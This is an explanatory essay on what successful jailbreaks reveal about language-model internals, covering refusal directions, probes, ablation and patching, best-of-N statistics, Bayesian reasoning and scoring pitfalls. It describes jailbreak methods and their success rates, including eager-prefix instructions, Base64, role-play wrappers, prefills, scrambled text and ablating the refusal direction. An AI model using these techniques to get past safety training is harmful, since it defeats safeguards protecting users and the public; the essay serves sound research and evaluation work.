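# What Successful Attacks on AI Models Reveal About Their Internals

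## What does it mean to infer a model's internals from an attack?

An attack on a neural network is an input, or a change to the network itself, chosen to make the network err or do what its developers trained it not to do. The most familiar attack on chat models is the jailbreak, which gets the model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Security teams use jailbreaks to find and repair weaknesses, but researchers also use them as evidence about how the network works inside. They have concluded from jailbreaks, for example, that a model holds several personas, or that its safety training affects only the first words of a reply. These conclusions infer a mechanism from behaviour, and several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A successful attack therefore supports an explanation only to the extent that the result would probably have been different if a rival explanation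 were true.

In a mild example from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 refused to say which tools a person needs to cut down a stop sign. It answered when the same question came with an instruction to begin with an eager phrase. Inferring the model's internals from this attack means asking what happened inside the network to change the response.

The model may not have recognised the harm, because the cheerful framing changed how the network represented the question and made it resemble a joke or an ordinary query about tools. (A network "recognises" harm, in this sense, if its internal numbers separate harmful requests from harmless ones. This implies no awareness.) Or the model may have recognised the harm, but the instruction interfered with some later step between detecting a bad request and declining it. A third possibility is that the model was writing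 as a character who would comply. Language models learn from stories and forum threads as well as from manuals, and a speaker who opens eagerly is usually about to help. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, mention this last idea as one hypothesis for why socially manipulative prompts work.

All three explanations predict that the user will see advice about tools instead of a refusal, but they predict different things inside the network. If the model missed the harm, the internal signal of harm should already be weak at the end of the request. If the model recognized the harm but failed to refuse, that signal should be strong there, and the signal for refusing should be weak where the reply begins. If the model took on a character, whatever represents the speaker should change. The harm signal could then be weak or strong,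 since a fictional villain can know exactly what is harmful. The explanation may also vary between jailbreaks, as *HARC* (2026) describes three different internal patterns behind three kinds of successful attack. The difference matters in practice because a developer can build a monitor on the harm signal only if that signal survives the attack.

### From the request to the first word of the reply

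Chat models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the network keeps a running vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. It starts as a stored vector for that token. Each layer then reads it and adds to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The intermediate numbers it computes are its activations.

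Attention in these models lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so whatever the request contributes to the reply must travel forward to the tokens where the reply begins. Each layer also adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so a signal that an early layer writes can remain readable many layers later unless something cancels it. Researchers can therefore look for a "harm" signal at one token and check whether it reaches another.

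Developers first train a base model to predict how a text continues. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that such a model already works as a crude assistant if its input looks like a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, because a helpful answer is then the most likely continuation. Post-training reinforces the replies that developers prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. Marks and colleagues argue that it mainly refines one persona, "the Assistant", among the many that the base model can write as. Attacks may or may not support that view, but it makes the character explanation more specific, since under it a jailbreak would shift the network away from the Assistant or towards a different version of it.

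Instruction tuning puts every conversation in a fixed format, the chat template, which uses special control tokens to mark whose turn it is (*ChatBug*, 2024). The user's request sits between these tokens. The network processes the request, then the tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's, before it produces a word.

The model produces the first word of its reply from the vector at the last of the marker tokens that introduce the response, and a refusal often shows in that word ("Sorry"). Because the markers are the same for every request, any difference between their activations must come from the text before them. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, therefore measure the request tokens and these markers separately. A harm signal can be present in one place and faint in the other.

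### Tools for looking inside

Most of the methods use directions. A vector of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space along which some property, such as harmfulness, seems to vary. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by running chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaging each group's activations at the template tokens after the request, and subtracting one average from the other. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, took the same kind of difference at the last token of the request itself to get what they call the harmfulness direction.

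A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) built one that separated harmful from harmless requests with an average accuracy of 98.7 per cent across the models they studied. High accuracy does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads, or that the probe reads what its name suggests. Leong and colleagues treat their probe as a measure of whether the model will comply, but they built it from harmful and harmless requests, and a well-behaved model refuses exactly the harmful requests. Such data alone cannot show whether a probe tracks harm or refusal, which is the difference between the first two explanations of the stop-sign reply.

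The remaining methods intervene on the network, so they can test whether it uses a signal. In steering, the experimenter adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Ablation removes something from a model to see which behaviour disappears with it. For a direction *r* of length one, the experimenter replaces each activation vector *x* with *x* − (*r* · *x*)*r*, which removes the component of *x* along *r* and leaves the rest unchanged. After this operation, Meta's Llama 3 8B wrote a defamatory article that it had previously refused to write. The direction is called the "refusal direction" because of this effect on behaviour, but Arditi and colleagues say that it might stand for harm or danger, or have no simple meaning.

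Patching replaces activations in one run with those from another. Leong and colleagues ran models on a harmful request but swapped in activations recorded on a harmless one, either at the tokens of the request or at the template tokens after it. Swapping at the template tokens changed their compliance measure sharply, even when they patched only a few attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer), while swapping at the request tokens changed it much less. When they kept up the template swap as the model wrote its reply, the model complied about as often as it did under established jailbreaks, though the request itself was unchanged. This suggests that in these models the decision to refuse depends heavily on the information that reaches the template tokens.

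To use directions or probes, researchers must already know which property to look for. They don't need to know this to use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then work out what each feature responds to. Marks and colleagues cite a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that is active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and that strengthens or weakens misaligned behaviour when researchers steer with it.

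### Attacks sorted by what they change

Surveys usually sort attacks to help defenders. *SoK* (2025) separates prompt modification, automated search without access to the network's internals, and attacks that require such access. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) extracts 2,521 distinct groups of attacks from 932 papers and arranges their types by the attacker's target and the layer of defence that the attack gets past. This arrangement helps find gaps in security tests but is less useful for inferring a model's internals. It places both a request in cipher and a meaningless string from an automated search under "obfuscation" because both get past input filters, although the cipher rewrites the request and the string leaves it readable.

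It is more useful here to classify attacks by what they change. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks on the input from attacks on activations and on weights (the numbers set by training, which stay fixed while the model runs). The table below divides input attacks further, because they enter the computation at different points.

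| What the attack changes | Example | What its success can bear on |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the request | A role-play story around the request; a translation into code | Which phrasings and contexts the safety training covers |
| An added string | An optimised suffix, found by automated search | Which computations the string disturbs while the request stays the same |
| The start of the reply | A prefill, text that the model must continue as its own | How far refusal depends on the first words of the reply |
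| The activations | Ablation of the refusal direction | Whether that direction has a causal role in refusal |
| The weights | Further training on a few examples | Whether an ability survived the training meant to suppress it |

Neighbouring rows are easy to confuse. The stop-sign attack changed the wording of the request by asking GPT-4 to begin with an eager phrase, so the model first had to follow that instruction. With a prefill, the attacker writes the opening into the model's turn and the model continues from there, as in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of one-line prefills. A successful prefill is therefore no evidence that the model would have chosen such an opening. The distinction between attacks on activations and attacks on weights is even smaller. Arditi and colleagues show that building their ablation permanently into the weights gives a mathematically equivalent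 result, so in that case the two kinds of attack support the same claim.

Attacks on activations and weights have an advantage over prompts as evidence because the experimenter knows what changed inside the model. A prompt alters thousands of activations at once, and its success does not show which ones mattered. However, changing activations or weights directly may put the network into a state that no prompt would produce, and a finding about that state may not explain any ordinary jailbreak. Failed attacks also differ in how much they reveal. Che and colleagues note that nobody can search all possible inputs, so the worst behaviour that prompts have elicited is only a lower bound on what they could elicit. A model that has resisted every prompt so far may still contain what the attacker was looking for.

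### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Systematic attempts to explain jailbreaks began with attacks that relied on a prompt's wording, tested on closed models whose activations outsiders could not see. Wei and colleagues proposed two ways safety training fails. Under competing objectives, a prompt creates a conflict between the model's safety training and its training to predict text and follow instructions. For example, an instruction to start with an eager phrase is harmless in itself, so the model follows it, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation. Under mismatched generalisation, the model has learnt from pretraining to handle kinds of input that the narrower safety training never covered. Their main example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, which GPT-4 can read.

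They tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the developers' own safety tests. They labelled each attempt by hand according to whether the model refused, gave an on-topic answer, or did something unclear. The attack success rate was the share of attempts that got an on-topic answer, whatever its quality. With no attack, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 requests (3 per cent).

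Some of the comparisons were well chosen. Telling GPT-4 to begin its answer with an eager opening succeeded on 22 per cent of requests, but telling it to begin with "Hello!" succeeded on only 6 per cent. Rules that forbade the usual phrases of refusal succeeded on 25 per cent, while the opposite rules succeeded on none. With only 32 requests, these are small numbers (seven successes against two, and eight against zero), but both comparisons make it unlikely that just any odd instruction would have worked.

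These results do little to favour any one of the three explanations of the stop-sign reply, because all three predict the gap between an eager phrase and "Hello!". An eager phrase could make the request look innocent, crowd out the refusal, or belong to a willing character, and "Hello!" would do none of these things.

Base64-encoded requests succeeded on 34 per cent of trials with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an unclear response to 91 per cent of them and failed on a harmless request in the same encoding. This fits the claim that the attack needs a model that can read Base64, and it counts against the idea that any strange-looking input disables a model's safety training. But it does not show where GPT-4's safety training failed. The network may have decoded the request without representing it as harmful, or represented it as harmful without producing the refusal that normally follows in plain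 English.

Failed attacks can also give a misleading picture of a model's internals. A role-play prompt known as AIM succeeded on 75 per cent of requests with GPT-4 but never with Claude v1.3. Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play wrapper, so it may have learnt to reject the wrapper rather than recognise the harm inside it.

Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation are claims about what training rewarded and which inputs it covered. They don't explain what the trained network computes when it receives a jailbreak, and Wei and colleagues acknowledged that closed models had limited them to "indirect confirmation". *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the pair a "prominent hypothesis" but says the reasons for such failures are insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning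 Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation much as Wei and colleagues did, by combining attacks that a model resists singly and counting how often the combination succeeds. Once capable chat models with public weights were available, researchers could also examine the activations during an attack. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) ran 18 of the jailbreaks from the 2023 study and six of their own on the open model Vicuna 13B, and recorded the activations at the end of each request as well as the reply.

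## When does an attack's success favour one explanation over another?

A record of activations holds more detail than a count of replies, but either one supports an explanation only by comparison with what a rival explanation would have led researchers to expect. Probability theory gives this comparison an exact form. If H1 and H2 are two explanations of an attack and *x* is the result, then

P(H1 | *x*) / P(H2 | *x*) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(*x* | H1) / P(*x* | H2)]

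The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are how much more credible H1 was than H2 before the experiment. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if H1 is true, divided by its probability if H2 is true. A successful attack is therefore evidence for H1 over H2 only if success was less probable under H2.

Suppose a role-play attack would succeed with probability 0.6 if the story hides the harm from the network, and with probability 0.2 if the network recognises the harm anyway. One success has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.2, or 3, in favour of the hidden-harm explanation, and moves even odds to 3 to 1. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 9 for that explanation should move only to 1 to 3, and so should still think it less likely. A failure favours the other explanation, since its likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.8, which moves even odds to 1 to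 2.

Ratios from independent trials multiply, so three successes in this example would give a ratio of 27. But if the chance of success is 0.6 under both explanations, the ratio is 1, and a thousand successes don't change the odds. The stop-sign reply had this problem because it was expected under all three explanations. Repeating the attack on more requests would have shown that it was reliable, but not why it worked.

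The numbers in such examples are invented, and real ones are hard to get because an explanation such as "the model did not recognise the harm" does not imply any particular success rate. Researchers can still often judge which explanation makes a result more probable, and whether the difference is large. If they cannot say what the rival explanation predicts, they do not yet know whether their result is evidence for their own.

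### How searching weakens a success

Attackers seldom stop after one try. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *N* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The table compares an explanation that implies *p* = 0.05 with one that implies *p* = 0.005.

| Tries | Chance of at least one success if *p* = 0.05 | Chance if *p* = 0.005 | Ratio for "at least one success", favouring 0.05 | Ratio for "no success", favouring 0.005 |
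|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 40% | 4.9% | 8.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 39% | 2.5 | about 100 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99.3% | 1.01 | about 10²⁰ |

After a thousand tries, both explanations make at least one success nearly certain, so a success is almost no evidence about which is true. Failure becomes stronger evidence as the number of tries grows, and a hundred failures in a row favour the explanation with the lower chance of success per try by about 100 to 1.

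Much of the loss comes from reporting only that the search succeeded. Exactly one success in 100 tries favours the lower value by about 10 to 1, while five successes favour the higher value by about 1,200 to 1, but both count as "the attack succeeded within 100 tries". Readers can tell these cases apart if the paper gives the number of successes and the number of tries.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) showed in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that a crude attack can often succeed if it is tried enough times. Their program made random changes to a request, such as odd capitalisation and scrambled letters, and kept trying new versions until one worked or it reached a limit. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and reviewed apparent successes by hand. Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6 per cent of the requests when asked once in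 plain wording, 41 per cent within 100 altered versions, and 78 per cent within 10,000.

The 78 per cent success rate could mean that safety training did not cover scrambled text, but it could also reflect chance. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so a model that occasionally starts a compliant reply might comply at least once in 10,000 tries, whatever the spelling. Hughes and colleagues tested the chance explanation by giving the plain wording and the altered versions 500 tries each. On the strongest models from three developers, the altered versions succeeded on between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as plain repetition did. This is good evidence that variation in the input matters, but weaker evidence about how it matters, because the researchers found no significant relationship between the alterations that worked and the content of the requests.

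The number of tries allowed can change which attack looks stronger. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared random alterations with another attack on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Random alterations did worse when each attack had one try per request and better when each had 15. Someone who assumes that the more successful attack exploits the model's larger weakness could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the number of tries.

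Searching also makes it more likely that a scoring mistake will be counted as a success. If a judge wrongly passes 1 per cent of harmless replies, it will pass at least one in a batch of 100 about 63 per cent of the time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 7B unchanged, 100 times each. A rule that only looked for refusal phrases counted at least one success on every request, while a language model with stricter criteria did so on half of them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training had made unsafe replies unlikely but not impossible. They may well be right, but some of the replies were incoherent or off the subject, and nobody had measured how often the stricter judge passed such replies by mistake, so we can't tell from the 50 per cent figure how much unsafe behaviour remained.

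### When the tries are not independent

The formula for *N* tries assumes that every try has the same chance of success. Suppose half of a set of requests succeed with probability 0.1 per try and the other half never succeed. The average is 0.05, from which the formula predicts that 99.4 per cent will succeed within 100 tries, but only 50 per cent will. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a less extreme version of this in the data from Hughes and colleagues. For each request, the chance of continued failure shrank exponentially with more tries, as the formula requires. The average across requests shrank much more slowly, because a few requests had tiny chances of success. A likelihood ratio calculated from the average alone can therefore be badly wrong.

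Repeating one prompt is also different from trying new ones. When Hughes and colleagues resampled text prompts that had already worked, they got harmful replies only about 30 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token). At a temperature of 0, which removes nearly all the randomness, a given prompt tended either to work consistently or to fail consistently, so a hundred repeats carry little more information than one. Testing a second model is not a fully independent check either, because requests that were hard to break on one model were usually hard on others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Many attacks also base each try on the result of the last, so the tries are not independent.

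*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) models the difference between new prompts and repeats mathematically. In the model, each altered version of a request has a barrier of random height between safe and unsafe replies, and all completions of that version share the same barrier. A set of 100 completions therefore samples 100 barriers if each completion comes from a different version, but only one if they all come from the same version.

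The success curve gives only limited support to the physical picture of barriers. Feng and colleagues assumed no barriers. They let the chance of success vary between requests according to a standard statistical distribution, and from 100 tries they predicted success rates at 1,000 with an average error under two percentage points. Biroli's model, fitted to at most 100 altered versions, predicted success rates out to 10,000. Different assumptions can therefore produce similar curves. The two models' predictions differ for large numbers of tries, where Feng and colleagues expect failures to decline as a fixed power of the number of tries and Biroli expects the power to drift. Measurements in that range can help choose between the formulas, but evidence for an actual barrier has to come from the activations, which Biroli also examined.

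### Assumptions that absorb an unwelcome result

Researchers can usually keep an explanation after its prediction fails, because every prediction also depends on other assumptions. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this argument early in the twentieth century in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. To predict an observation, a physicist combines the hypothesis being tested with many others, including theories of how the instruments work. A failed prediction shows that at least one of these hypotheses is wrong, but not which one. In one of Duhem's examples, Otto Wiener tested a claim about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. The claim implied a pattern of bands, and Wiener rejected it when the bands did not appear. Henri Poincaré then showed that physicists could keep the claim if they changed their assumption about what the brightness of light measures.

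Probes leave the same kind of escape. Let H1 be the explanation that an attack hides the harm from the network, and H2 the explanation that the network recognises the harm but fails to refuse. If a probe really reads recognition of harm, it might find a weak signal with probability 0.9 under H1 and 0.1 under H2, a ratio of 9. If the probe reads something unrelated, a weak signal might have probability 0.5 under both. A researcher who is 60 per cent sure of the probe should average the two cases:

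(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.74 / 0.26 ≈ 2.8

Doubt about the probe has cut the strength of the evidence from 9 to less than 3. A defender of H1 can use the same doubt to discount a *strong* signal. Experiments that check the probe can therefore be more useful than further readings from it.

Duhem describes a stricter custom in physiology, where an experimenter may blame an unpredicted movement on a secondary cause only if a special experiment has given evidence of that cause. The same rule works well for attacks on models. The AIM role-play failed on Claude v1.3, which seems to count against the idea that role-play succeeds by calling up a willing character. Blaming the AIM wrapper for the failure would be a mere excuse without separate evidence, but Claude also refused a harmless request in the same wrapper.

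Where no such check exists, Duhem relies on what he calls good sense. For example, Jean-Baptiste Biot repeatedly revised the theory that light consists of particles in order to defend it. He gave it up when Léon Foucault's experiment showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air, although he could have kept revising it without contradicting himself.

In *Strong Inference*, the biophysicist John Platt (1964) asks scientists to write down several hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one, get a clean result, and repeat the process with the hypotheses that survive. He suggests asking what experiment could disprove a given hypothesis and what hypothesis a given experiment disproves. He describes a chemistry professor who explains why a bond is longer in one compound than in another, hears from a student that it is actually shorter, and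 explains that just as easily. Accounts of jailbreaks can have the same problem. No result could count against an account that treats a successful role-play as evidence that another character took over, a failed one as evidence that the Assistant held firm, and even a meaningless suffix as a cue to a new character.

The review *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?* notes that Platt's article drew severe criticism for idealising the fields it held up as models and for its treatment of history and philosophy. Duhem had already raised a deeper problem. Eliminating every hypothesis but one proves the remaining one only if the list was complete, and nobody can know that it was. Foucault seemed to have settled whether light was particles or waves in an ether, until James Clerk Maxwell showed that it could equally be an electrical disturbance. Researchers have been proposing explanations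 of neural networks for only a few years, so their list is probably incomplete.

In *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo similarly objects that likelihood ratios can heavily favour one hypothesis over another even when both are poor. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so favours "90 per cent of swans are white", but it barely tests whether the figure is 90 per cent. The comparison between an eager opening and "Hello!" had the same weakness, because it counted against a poor rival without distinguishing between the three serious explanations.

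Her other objection concerns explanations constructed to fit the result. She quotes the statistician George Barnard's point that there is always the rival hypothesis "that things just had to turn out the way they actually did", and no hypothesis can have a higher likelihood. By the same formula as for searching, a researcher who tries 20 false explanations on a finished experiment, each with a 5 per cent chance of fitting by accident, has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that fits. One answer is to assign a tailor-made explanation very low prior odds. But Platt repeats the geologist T. C. Chamberlin's warning that people grow fond of their own hypotheses, so they may be unwilling to assign them low odds.

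Mayo's (2018) remedy, in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, is to examine the whole procedure as well as the data. A claim passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and the procedure would very probably have produced worse agreement had the claim been false. Mayo calls the outcome "bad evidence, no test" when the method was practically guaranteed to find agreement. A search through 10,000 prompts for one success fits this description if the rival explanation also made a success nearly certain.

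### Results that can discriminate

One kind of result that these requirements favour is a correct prediction that researchers stated before they ran the attack, because they cannot have shaped the explanation to fit the outcome. Duhem's example is Neptune, whose position astronomers worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone found it with a telescope. In an attack study, researchers might predict which requests the attack will fail on, or the token at which the harm signal will fade. The prediction also has to be risky. Predicting that "some prompt will succeed within 1,000 tries" is worthless even if done in advance, because it would probably come true whichever explanation was right.

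When an attack succeeds on some kinds of request and fails on others, the pattern can help distinguish between explanations even if each success alone does not. A physiologist who believes that the front roots of the spinal nerves carry only motor fibres expects cutting one to cause a loss of movement but not of feeling. Losing both would suggest general damage. Similarly, suppose an attack works either by hiding a particular cue, such as a dangerous word, or by weakening refusal in general. If the chance of success on requests that contain the cue is 0.6 under both explanations, a success there has a likelihood ratio of 1 and favours neither. For harmful requests without the cue, the chance is 0.1 under the hidden-cue explanation and still 0.6 under the other. Each failure on these requests favours the hidden-cue explanation by a ratio of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and ten independent failures favour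 it by a ratio above 3,000. All the evidence in this example comes from failures, which a collection of successful jailbreaks would leave out.

A task on which the rival explanations predict opposite outputs is better still. In Foucault's experiment, light should have travelled faster in water than in air if it were made of particles, and more slowly if it were a wave. Platt recalls a similar test from chemistry. If the bonds in benzene alternated, there should be five compounds of a certain type, and if they were all equivalent there should be three; chemists found three. Compliance with a harmful request is a poor test because "the model missed the harm" and "the model recognised the harm but did not refuse" both predict it. An experimenter could leave the attack in place and ask the model to label the request as harmful or harmless. The model should answer "harmless" if it missed the harm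 and "harmful" if it recognised it. Duhem's problem remains, since the network might produce the label by a different route from the one that normally leads to refusal, but a further experiment can address that specific worry.

Finally, an experimenter can intervene on the supposed cause and see whether the effect reverses. In Platt's account, Louis Pasteur tested whether bacteria were falling into his flasks by giving the flasks S-shaped necks to keep bacteria out. If an attack works by weakening the refusal signal, restoring the signal while the attack text stays in place should make the model refuse again. If the weak signal is only a by-product, the model should keep complying.

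The amount of the refusal direction that an experimenter adds back matters, because Arditi and colleagues made a model refuse even a harmless question about yoga by adding this direction. If refusal returns only when the experimenter adds a very large amount, the result shows only that adding the direction causes refusals, which was already known. The experimenter should therefore restore the signal to its usual level on harmful requests, then check that harmless requests still get answers and that arbitrary vectors of the same size don't work equally well. Even if refusal returns and both checks succeed, other components might also have passed the same test.

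### The four cells

Each of these designs includes cases in which the supposed cause is missing or the attack fails. Drawing up a table before the experiment shows which cases a study still lacks. The letters in the table stand for numbers of trials.

| | The attack succeeds | The attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| **The supposed cause is present** | *a* = ? | *b* = ? |
| **The supposed cause is absent** | *c* = ? | *d* = ? |

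Suppose the proposed cause of success is a weak harm signal at the end of the request. A researcher collects 50 successful jailbreaks and finds a weak signal in 45 of them, which fills the left column with *a* = 45 and *c* = 5. These counts can't show whether a weak signal helps explain success until they are compared with failed attacks. If 45 of 50 failed attacks also have a weak signal, then a weak signal is equally common in both groups and does nothing to explain success. If only 5 do, a weak signal is nine times as common among the successes.

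Filling only the top row fails for a similar reason. Suppose the researcher weakens the signal in 50 trials and the attack succeeds in 30. Without the bottom row, the researcher can't tell whether the attack would have succeeded just as often anyway. Collecting only *a* and *d*, the cases that agree with the explanation, is worse, because any number of contrary cases could belong in the two empty cells.

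Sorting finished trials by the strength of the model's harm signal, then comparing how often the attacks succeeded, can mislead. Longer prompts, for instance, might both weaken the signal and succeed more often for an unrelated reason. It is safer to run every prompt twice, once with the signal weakened and once with it at normal strength, so that both groups contain the same prompts.

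## What must be ruled out before a successful attack counts as evidence?

Filling in such a table requires researchers to tell a successful attack from a failed one. Most researchers use one of three scoring rules. The simplest is to search for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count a success if the reply contains none. The second is to have a classifier or another language model check whether the reply contains the harmful content the user requested. The third is to sort replies into refusals, harmful compliance and everything else, which includes gibberish, harmless evasions and answers to some other question.

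Suppose an attack produces 40 refusals, 15 harmful answers and 45 replies that are neither. Phrase matching would give a success rate of 60 per cent, and a perfect judge of harmful content would give 15 per cent. Only the three-way labels show that the most common result was neither refusal nor compliance, which matters when explaining what the network did.

Real replies can produce even larger gaps. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 requests for each, and scored the replies in three ways. The table gives averages over the three models for four of the attacks and for the unmodified requests.

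| Attack | No refusal phrase found | Trained classifier | Language model judging content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training data | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| Fictional scene | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| Optimised suffix | 66% | 21% | 27% |
| None | 13% | 1% | 8% |

When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the translation replies from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The model had apparently treated translation as the task. The content judge found four harmful answers in 150 cases, so there was hardly any compliance to explain. The 96 per cent figure on its own therefore doesn't show that safety training fails to reach rarely used languages.

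No rule was consistently stricter than the others, since the classifier passed far more of the translation replies than the content judge did but none of the fictional ones. The fictional and suffix attacks had only one reply per request, so the differences there came entirely from the scoring. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for the replies, so the table can't show which rule was right.

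The most useful scoring rules for inferring internals separate garbled replies from refusals, because the two point to different events in the network. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a judge that labels replies as safe, jailbroken or incomprehensible.

### Comparing success rates from different studies

Explanations of why an attack succeeded often rest on a comparison, such as the claim that one attack beats another because it exploits a deeper weakness. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these comparisons fail because the studies measured different quantities or measured the same quantity with different errors.

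One study reported 89 per cent success for an attack that varies a model's sampling settings, against 31 per cent for optimised suffixes. But the first attack had 392 replies per request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while the second had only one. Even an attack that works on 1 per cent of tries would probably succeed at least once in 392, so the two figures are weak evidence of which attack is more effective per try.

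Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and got at least one success on 83 per cent of them. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 tries each, reported 88 per cent for the best attack on this model and less than 60 per cent for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, if a jailbreak does no better than repeating the unmodified request, its success is no reason to think that its wording did anything to the network.

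The second problem can arise even when two studies use the same judge. If α is the true success rate, a judge will on average report

measured rate = (share of true successes it passes) × α + (share of failures it passes) × (1 − α)

Suppose an attack truly succeeds 50 per cent of the time on each of two models. On the first model's replies, the judge passes 90 per cent of the successes and 30 per cent of the failures, so it reports a 60 per cent success rate. On the second model's replies, it passes 76 per cent of the successes and 16 per cent of the failures, so it reports 46 per cent. The judge classifies 80 per cent of the replies correctly in both cases, so a paper that gave only its overall accuracy would not show that the judge's errors created the difference between the models. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect a similar bias in comparisons between attacks, because meaningless suffixes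 may produce more of the confused replies that judges wrongly pass.

An attack can also appear to succeed because the request was harmless. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps or asked how adult websites charge for subscriptions. A model that answers these has not necessarily failed to refuse a harmful request, so its activations are poor evidence about how refusal fails.

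### Loss of ability

A reply can be on topic, harmful in tone and still wrong. It takes an expert to check whether dangerous instructions would work, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used questions with known answers instead. They took school mathematics and multiple-choice biology, made models refuse these subjects by instruction or by further training, and then applied jailbreaks. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that is missing from the answers the jailbroken model gives:

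tax = (accuracy before the refusal training − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy before the refusal training

The jailbreak tax is the proportion of its accuracy that a model loses under an attack. Refusals don't count towards it, so it measures something separate from the success rate. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94 per cent of the mathematics problems, but one attack that uses a second model to rewrite the prompt had a tax of about 91 per cent, which left an accuracy of roughly 8 per cent. A plain counter-instruction in the system prompt didn't reduce accuracy. Across attacks, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy.

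An attack that only stopped the model from refusing should leave its arithmetic alone, as the counter-instruction did. A large tax therefore shows that the attack changed something else as well. It may have disturbed the network's reasoning, or it may have buried the question in so much new context that the model answered a different one. (Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave the question itself alone, but it could still change everything around it.)

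Researchers measured how much attacks reduced the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which already refused many maths problems about bombs or drug trafficking. The strange subject matter could itself have caused mistakes, so they used the same problems reworded to be about unicorns and magic potions as the baseline. Some attacks got an answer more than 99 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26 per cent.

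Newer models often lose much less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, asked models multiple-choice science questions with and without 28 jailbreaks and compared the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its accuracy, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7 per cent. Nineteen of the jailbreaks were ciphers, and in the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues checked, models did better on the ciphers they could decode. Much of Haiku's loss therefore seems to come from failing to read the question. Nikolić and colleagues had not found that larger Llama models lost less than smaller ones, perhaps because few of their attacks depended on decoding.

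### Would any disturbance have done the same?

Even when a harmful answer is fully competent and correctly scored, the attack may have worked only because refusal is fragile, so that almost any large enough disturbance sometimes breaks it. This alternative explanation is most important to rule out for attacks on activations, where an experimenter adds a vector that supposedly stands for a villain or for obedience, sees the model comply, and attributes the compliance to what the vector represents.

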